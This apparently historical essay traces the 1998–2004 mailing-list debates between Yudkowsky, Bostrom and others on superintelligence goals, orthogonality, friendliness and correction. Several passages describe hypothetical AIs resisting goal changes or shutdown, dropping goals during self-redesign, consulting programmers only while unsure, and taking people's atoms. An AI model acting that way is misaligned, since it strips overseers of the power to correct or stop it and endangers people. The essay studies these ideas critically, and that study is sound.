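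Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer" and asked Bostrom to define "human". An AI with too rigid a definition might keep people alive for ever but forbid them to upload themselves or even relieve their boredom, and he would prefer a quick death. He thought errors in the original goal would either cancel out as the AI developed or build up until it was superintelligent and insane. He gave coercions a 1 per cent chance of leading to "paradise" instead of extermination, and only if enhancing human intelligence was banned or people were subjected to the same coercions. He also thought it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans.

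The next day, Bostrom (1998) set out his two-step plan. People would define a moral system that greatly valued their survival and their gradual change into posthumans, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. The definition would not need to be perfect, because a superintelligence could work out how people had meant their moral terms to apply. He also suggested a clause that let humans or their descendants override the other rules democratically. His answer to the question of what would happen if they got it wrong was "Then possibly we're fucked."

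The clause deals fairly well with the rigid definition, since people trapped by it could vote to change it. But the clause needs definitions too. Someone has to decide who counts as a descendant, and whether a superintelligence may persuade the voters or alter their minds before they vote. Bostrom's appeal to intended meanings also works only if the superintelligence cares about what its makers intended. He saw this, and by late February 1999 he was proposing to give it an explicit desire to interpret its values as its makers had meant them. They would have to install that desire without mistakes too. Yudkowsky had not shown that errors must either vanish or grow. An error might stay the same size, and an AI that accepted correction might let people reduce it.

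Bostrom and Yudkowsky judged delay by different goals. Suppose humanity has a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself in any year before the singularity, and a 50 per cent chance of surviving the singularity if it happens now. If the goal is for people to survive, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the 50 per cent to more than about 50.5 per cent (0.99 × 0.505 ≈ 0.5). If the goal is for a singularity to happen whether or not people survive it, waiting only reduces the chance of success by 1 per cent. Yudkowsky said that he did not morally care when the singularity came, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so, and that he was in a hurry only because humanity might wipe itself out first. He told Bostrom that delay always did harm, though the circumstances could affect how much.

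Yudkowsky compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard while it was still slow enough and getting into the driver's seat, even if favouring human survival was slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive". He added that there was enough room in the universe to be generous, and that if human life did have great moral value, a superintelligence that destroyed it would have done something hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

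Billy Brown, another list member, agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on an AI that rewrote itself, and asked why anyone should build such an AI. He preferred a powerful tool without consciousness, which would stop running when it finished its task. It would improve itself more slowly than a seed AI, but people could build it sooner and use it to start enhancing their own minds. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both assumed that the machine would be an agent with lasting goals of its own.

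### Two AIs redesign themselves

The argument resumed in February 1999 over a draft FAQ on transhumanism, which suggested giving posthuman minds a moral code. Brown called that mind control and doubted that it would last. Bostrom compared it to raising a child, arguing that parents who teach their children values are not overriding the wishes of someone who already exists. He was also willing to let a superintelligence change its fundamental values, because if respect for human rights was one of them, "it will not *want* to change them".

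He then pointed out that starting an AI with respect for human rights should be harmless on Yudkowsky's own theory, because if there was an objective morality, a free and superintelligent AI would discover it and correct the starting value. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with this as an outcome of the debate, but happier if the AI derived the same goal from its knowledge. He worried that an AI might go insane when a fixed goal conflicted with a slightly different version it had worked out for itself.

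In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) tried to show why the difference mattered by imagining two AIs with nearly the same design. Bostrom's AI begins with the goal of maximising joy, which has no justification and is exempt from checking. Yudkowsky's has an interim goal system that treats pleasure as probably good. Both have precautions such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans". In Yudkowsky's AI these are conclusions with reasons, while in Bostrom's they are certainties, further fixed goals or special code. At first the two make essentially the same choices.

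Both AIs then discover, as Yudkowsky himself had that day, that a "goal" is only stored reasoning that saves them from working out each decision afresh, and that there is a better way to store it. Yudkowsky's AI translates its reasons into the new system before it switches over, or shuts down if it forgets to. Bostrom's AI may decide that its unexplained goal was a by-product of the old storage method and drop the goal. It might then keep running under whatever coercions remained, while new goals formed from knowledge that nobody had selected for the purpose.

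Yudkowsky thought his AI did better because its goals were spread through its knowledge and could be rebuilt from the reasons behind them. In his view, fixed goals were an awkward exception to the rest of the design, and code was harder to carry over into a new system than thoughts. He also admitted that he had been "flat wrong" to expect an AI to keep a goal system well into superintelligence, and that any competent version of either AI would have asked for advice before changing its goals.

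The experiment depends on how Bostrom's AI judges a redesign. Its goal is joy, and a version of itself that no longer aimed at joy would probably produce less of it. The AI may well discard joy if it judges a redesign only by how efficiently it stores decisions. Two days later Brown asked what would happen when an AI decided to improve its own goal system, and Bostrom replied, "Improve according to what standard?" This is a good answer to the idea that an AI would deliberately discard its goal, but an AI could still try to carry its goal over and fail. Yudkowsky's advice to record the reasons for a goal still makes sense for that case. His own design offers people no guarantee, though, because the AI is supposed to drop its precautions if it finds better reasons against them.

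On 28 February Yudkowsky objected that people change their fundamental values all the time, as when they change religion. His own had started as "eat and sleep and survive", moved through serving humanity and bringing about a singularity, and become "do what is right". Bostrom replied that people are often not driven by the values they profess, and that "do what is right" was almost as empty as "do the best thing to do".

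To explain what he meant by a fundamental value, Bostrom described RatioBot, a robot that moves on a computer screen. It has a list that assigns a number to every possible state of its small world, and a module that simulates all sequences of moves ten steps ahead. It carries out the sequence that leads to the highest number. An improved model plans further ahead and sets itself subgoals. The subgoals change as it learns, but the list doesn't, and better planning only makes the robot better at reaching states with high numbers.

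RatioBot shows that planning ability and values can be separate parts of a machine, but not that every superintelligence would be built that way. Bostrom conceded that an AI of roughly human level might have conflicting values, as people do. Yudkowsky still trusted superhuman judgement, but he wrote on 2 March that he would actively oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity. He reasoned that any entity intelligent enough to do this without risking a horrible mistake should be able to succeed despite his opposition.

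### The orthogonality thesis since then

Bostrom's distinction between knowing what is good and wanting it has lasted better than anything else in the exchange, and Yudkowsky became one of its best-known defenders. In a blog post, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quoted a summary of the orthogonality thesis in which Yudkowsky wrote that AIs "are not automatically nice" and that "moral internalism is false". Caplan was answering Yudkowsky's case for the danger of AI point by point, but he agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

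Yudkowsky kept some of his engineering advice after he changed his mind about ethics. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that it is hard to make a smart AI believe falsehoods. In 1998 he had opposed lying to an AI because lies would interfere with its search for the right goal. The supplement expresses no hope that an AI would find that goal, and describes one that would rather not help people control AI because of "its own strange preferences".

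The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely they are, so people who accept it can still expect the usual ways of building AI to produce fairly decent ones. Bostrom himself could not think why anyone would build his bench-maker. Yudkowsky's question about the definition of "human" suggested how people might build something like it by accident, if they tried to write down a good goal and got it wrong. The paperclip example of 2003 depends on both men's points, because its superintelligence has a goal that nobody intended and sees no reason to give it up.

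## From hurrying to designing for safety, 1999 to 2003

While Yudkowsky and Bostrom were arguing about an AI's values, Yudkowsky had found a reason for haste that did not depend on any theory of ethics. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology, and he thought it might kill everyone before people had built anything smarter than themselves. In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving, "probably less", and offered these dates:

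| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanotechnological war | 2003 | before 2015 |
| A seed AI becomes a Power | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human becomes the first Power | 2025 | 2040 |

Yudkowsky had noticed the danger in 1997 or 1998, as he recalled in his 2008 autobiographical post *Raised in Technophilia*. Other technophiles were saying that defence against nanotechnological weapons would be easy, and some talked of unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. During this debate he realised that all intelligent life on Earth was at risk. He decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to do what he already planned.

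### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky argued for haste because he thought uploading would come too late. Turning a human into a Power would take far better nanotechnology than one person would need to destroy the world. A seed AI needed no nanotechnology and might come in time. He considered it a coin flip whether such an AI would be kind to people, but he thought this chance offered ten times as much hope as all the other happy outcomes put together, so he felt he could not be picky about what kind of singularity he accepted.

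If people survive only if AI arrives before the war and then turns out well, and the chance of its turning out well is 50 per cent, then an overall chance of 30 per cent requires a 60 per cent chance that AI arrives first. That figure is optimistic, because the most realistic dates put the war first. A delay that cut the chance of AI arriving first from 60 to 50 per cent would still be worthwhile if the extra time raised the chance of a good AI above 60 per cent. The case for haste therefore depends on the belief that programmers can do little to change the chance that AI turns out well. Yudkowsky held that belief in 1999, because he did not think anyone could fix the final goals of a sufficiently advanced mind.

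A list member who wrote as den Otter drew the opposite conclusion from the same dangers. Den Otter argued that any Power other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, because a human could not predict it and would be completely at its mercy. A rational person would therefore delay the singularity at almost any cost until he could become a Power himself. Den Otter thought that Yudkowsky had ranked the two dangers in the wrong order, since nanotechnology was only "monkeys with fancy toys". He proposed sitting out any war in a colony on Mars while research on uploading continued. Brown objected that an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, and probably several million people to advance its technology.

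Yudkowsky replied the same day that the plan would create a "snake-pit", because if only one person could become a Power, everybody would have a reason to sabotage everybody else. He argued that no individual's chance could be better than one in a hundred, and that Den Otter would do better to help build an AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. The programmer Michael Lorrey suggested screening the first candidates for uploading with lie detectors and an oath of office. Den Otter answered that the most dangerous people would pass the screening, and that even a kind person might turn into a genocidal Power. He preferred a small group whose members pooled their money and transcended at the same moment.

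Brown was less worried than either of them. He thought people had a very good chance of surviving advanced technology even without an early seed AI, because Powers would then emerge gradually and none would be invincible. If a seed AI did become a Power quickly, he expected it to move on from nanotechnology to something more exotic almost at once, so he could not see it caring about its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why not, arguing that if the Power was even slightly better off with people's atoms, everyone could die unless its builders had made sure it was ethical. Brown replied that an AI would invent its own ethics long before it became superintelligent.

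This reply doesn't answer the objection, since a mind can invent an ethics that permits taking people's atoms. Brown had come closer to Bostrom's view in another message from early 1999. Brown wrote that natural law, which nobody controls, would determine whether the first capable AI rapidly became superintelligent, and that the only useful precaution was to make sure seed AIs were sane "in case one of them actually works".

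Others criticized the forecasts or the haste. Sandberg complained that talk of sudden Powers had not been checked against reality. He argued that technology does not necessarily jump and that several groups usually reach a discovery at about the same time. In a September message that Brown quoted, the chemist Eugene Leitl wrote that rushing AI was at least as bad as rushing nanotechnology. Leitl thought it foolish to rely on the first Power to hold back so that everybody else could catch up.

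The dates were wrong. No nanotechnological war had happened by 2015 or has happened since, and no AI had redesigned itself into a Power by 2020. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) criticized Yudkowsky for a similar forecast, that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The error also affects the argument for hurrying, because spending an extra twenty years on an AI's goals would not have let a nanotechnological disaster happen first.

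Later readers have also simplified Yudkowsky's 1999 position. In March 1999 he wanted to rush to any AI that could become a Power, friendly or not. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, says he advocated a rush to friendly AI. He put the chance of surviving everything, including the coin flip over AI, at 30 per cent, but the post credits him with forecasting at least a 70 per cent chance of extinction from nanotechnology.

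### A plan and an institute

On 5 April, a week after Brown's last reply to Bostrom, Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a new mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". He hoped to attract internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers, and joked that he would let in any millionaire who thought he might be interested. The rules barred all but brief discussion of philosophy, ethics and morality, and barred discussion of whether a given future was desirable. Members who wanted to discuss these topics were to go back to the Extropians.

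*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) then described how to get there. Yudkowsky considered nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and AI the way to win. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought those dates were probably the deadline for beating nanotechnology, not because he thought them likely. Success meant that at least one transhuman mind existed with enough power to prevent a catastrophe. Failure meant the end of all intelligent life in the Solar System, though he allowed that billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

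Yudkowsky thought no private team could write so large a program in time, so he planned for volunteers to build the core of the AI as open-source software, as they had built Linux. The first products would be programming tools, starting with an intelligent debugger. Companies would adopt these to save money, and their profits would pay for better AI. He advised supporters to oppose any regulation of AI and to evade it if it passed, by moving the project to Australia or China if necessary. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would fund the prototype and later the seed AI.

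Before the institute existed, Yudkowsky (2000) reopened the argument with den Otter in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, a message of 12 March that set out two possibilities. If all sufficiently advanced minds end up with the same goals, nobody can do anything about it, and an uploaded human would be no safer than an AI. If they do not, people could build a mind with "momentum", which would carry out its original instructions for lack of anything better to do.

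He proposed to use this momentum for a "Sysop", a single Power that would let everyone upload and improve themselves and would stop them from harming each other. To prevent harm, it would have to stay more intelligent than the Powers it policed, and it would need either stronger physical defences than theirs or its own interface through which they had to act on the outside world. Although he distinguished its instructions from coercions, this was the first of his proposals in the exchange to make human welfare a working instruction for a Power, and it was quite close to what Bostrom had asked for in December 1998.

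Den Otter replied that any mind with a purpose must survive to achieve it, and that survival requires control over its surroundings. Other intelligent beings reduce that control, so the Sysop would come to treat them as threats. Yudkowsky had already answered part of this, saying that human selfishness came from evolution and that destroying people made no sense as a means of helping them. His answer works for an AI with the right goal, but den Otter's reasoning is sound for an AI with almost any other goal. It resembles a standard later argument for expecting AIs to resist being switched off.

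They also argued about the odds. Yudkowsky gave the Sysop route a 30 per cent chance and each member of den Otter's group of a thousand uploaders 0.1 per cent, because he assumed that only one of the thousand could win. When pressed, he admitted that he had pulled the 30 per cent "out of thin air". Den Otter suggested building three to ten Sysops that would act by majority vote, like the redundant computers on the Space Shuttle. Redundancy protects against independent faults, but Sysops built to one design would probably share its mistakes.

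Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with money from Brian Atkins. Its founders meant it to build a superintelligence, though it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning against superintelligence. In a note added to the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a private team would now design the seed AI and that the open-source method and the AI industry might be unnecessary. He explained the change by saying that he understood seed AI better and might need fewer resources, and he did not mention safety.

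### Friendliness as the goal

Eleven months later Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design for an AI that would benefit people and not harm them, however intelligent it became. He thought failure could deprive humanity of its future. One of his short summaries of friendliness was the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he meant for human readers and not as a specification for a machine.

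Friendliness is the AI's top goal in this design, and everything else, including self-improvement, has value only as a means to it. The AI treats its current description of friendliness as a revisable approximation of what its programmers were trying to convey, and their statements as evidence of what they meant. Yudkowsky called this external reference semantics. He added two other ways for the AI to correct mistakes. It would study the reasons and biases behind the programmers' moral judgements so that it could improve on those judgements, and it would examine the process that created it so that it could recognise a programming error even if the result was correct according to its code.

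To see why the uncertainty matters, suppose a plan is worth 10 units if it is friendly and −1,000 if it is not, and checking with the programmers lowers the value by 1. An AI that is certain the plan is friendly will not check, because checking would reduce the value from 10 to 9. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of a mistake, going ahead is worth −91 and checking is worth 8, so it checks. Once it puts the chance of a mistake below one in a thousand, it goes ahead without asking. The design keeps the AI open to correction only while the AI has good reason to doubt itself and to think that its programmers know better.

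Much of this came from the interim goal system, since the AI still started with a provisional goal and tried to learn the true one. But it now looked for that goal in human intentions and moral reasoning, rather than seeking one that was right for every mind. This took up Bostrom's suggestion of February 1999 that a superintelligence should want to interpret its values as its makers meant them.

Yudkowsky also still opposed Asimov's laws and any method that relied on deceiving the AI. He still wanted an AI that could do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. He had already called for human supervision in March 1999, when he drafted a precaution that a human should review any changes to an AI's goal system, because an AI with a slightly wrong goal would not want to change it back. Unlike friendliness, which was meant to last, that precaution was meant to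 end once the AI became a Power.

Bostrom's paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) moved the danger to the centre of his account. In its paperclip example, a superintelligence turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into facilities for making paperclips, and resists any attempt to change its goal. Citing Yudkowsky, he recommended making friendliness a superintelligence's top goal. He also thought that all humans, at least, should get a significant share of the benefits.

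Bostrom still held, as he had in 1998, that builders choose a superintelligence's values and that it will then want to keep them. He reasoned that a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. The new paper gave no comparable place to the democratic override from his two-step plan. More surprisingly, he used the nanotechnology argument that superintelligence, if it came first, could help people survive nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first they would have to survive both. He therefore concluded, in the best-known early paper on the paperclip danger, that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

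### What Yudkowsky remembered

Yudkowsky later described these years as a slow escape from a mistake. His accounts give reasons that don't appear in the old messages, but he warned in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once.

| Change of mind | Messages and papers of the time | Later accounts |
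| --- | --- | --- |
| Nanotechnology could end humanity | by March 1999 | 1997 or 1998 |
| An AI needs goals to fall back on if nothing is objectively right | 12 March 2000 | 2000 |
| Friendliness should be the top goal | June 2001 | 2001, as a contingency plan |
| The old design would have killed everyone, and coding must wait | by December 2004 | late 2002 or 2003 |

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky traced the second change to the thought that his funder, Atkins, would probably prefer not to die even if life turned out to be meaningless. Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project that ignored this. The post describes Atkins as already paying for the institute, which did not exist until July, four months after the message to den Otter about momentum. Unless Atkins was supporting Yudkowsky before the founding, the worry about him explains why Yudkowsky began to work seriously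 on the problem, but not how he first thought of it. Den Otter, who had spent a year refusing to be at an AI's mercy, may deserve some of the credit for that.

The final change came while Yudkowsky was inventing a physical effect for a science-fiction story. The effect forced particular outcomes to occur without any mind behind it. He compared it with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw all three as processes that push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He then pictured a mind as a model that links actions to outcomes, plus a function that ranks the outcomes. If the function changed, the same machinery would steer towards something else. This closely resembles Bostrom's RatioBot, which Yudkowsky had been shown in 1999.

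He later concluded that his old design would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. An AI searching for an unknown goal has a reason to collect whatever would help with any goal. If there is no goal to find, it never stops collecting, and it would use the atoms in people's bodies too.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky's post of 30 September 2008, dates this to late 2002, while the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* gives 2003. In the post, he wrote that he had argued for tolerating the risk of a basic mistake without ever really believing that the mistake could kill him. He now had to say that he was not ready to write code, which lowered his status among AI researchers. In 2001 he had still planned to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

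The most useful check on the 2008 posts is a message Yudkowsky sent on 29 December 2004 to SL4, a later mailing list on the singularity. By then he was insisting that building safe AI was harder than building AI, and that he would use only algorithms whose workings he understood. He also explained why he had once believed in "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. Relatives and others had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it had made him prone to the opposite mistake about AIs.

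That phrase overstates how confident he had been. By September 1998 he doubted that ethical Powers would spare people, in March 1999 he called the outcome a coin flip, and in March 2000 he told den Otter that there was a significant chance of AIs wiping everyone out. He had lacked a reason to think that careful design could improve the odds. There was still a race in 2004, but it was now between a friendly AI and one that somebody "hacks together".

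### How far the movement changed

In an essay, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier traces a shift in transhumanist thought from boundless expansion to existential threat. Yudkowsky's public writing from 1996 to 2003 follows that order. But Vinge had already written about extinction in 1993, and in 1999 the fear of extinction made Yudkowsky more eager for a singularity. He also kept the idea of expansion, and *Creating Friendly AI* includes a superintelligence that acts as the operating system of a solar system.

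A University of Antwerp working paper interprets the emphasis on safety as a strategy. Some evidence from 2000 supports this. Yudkowsky presented the Sysop to den Otter as the best option available to someone with den Otter's goals, and he said he first took fallback goals seriously partly because people who wanted to live might otherwise back a rival project. Strategy explains the later change less well, because Yudkowsky was trying to attract money and programmers and had little to gain by announcing that he did not know how to proceed.

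Many of the others never made this change. When *Creating Friendly AI* came out, Goertzel called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he accepted that advanced AI might threaten human existence, but complained that he had found no clear argument for the institute's much stronger claim about AI without a provably friendly design.

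More, Sandberg and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More debated Yudkowsky online in an event reported in January 2026, and still disagreed. Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI built with current methods to kill everyone. Vita-More objected to his certainty, and Sandberg took a position between them. More, who in 1998 had expected a surge rather than a singularity, argued that such an AI might be the best chance for people alive today to escape death from ageing.

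Current deaths are a better reason for haste than the nanotechnology deadline, because they are certain. Roughly 60 million people die each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's population. Even if an AI could prevent all of these deaths, and only people now alive counted, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the AI killing everyone by one percentage point. Yudkowsky and More disagree about whether a delay would do that, and about how large the danger is.
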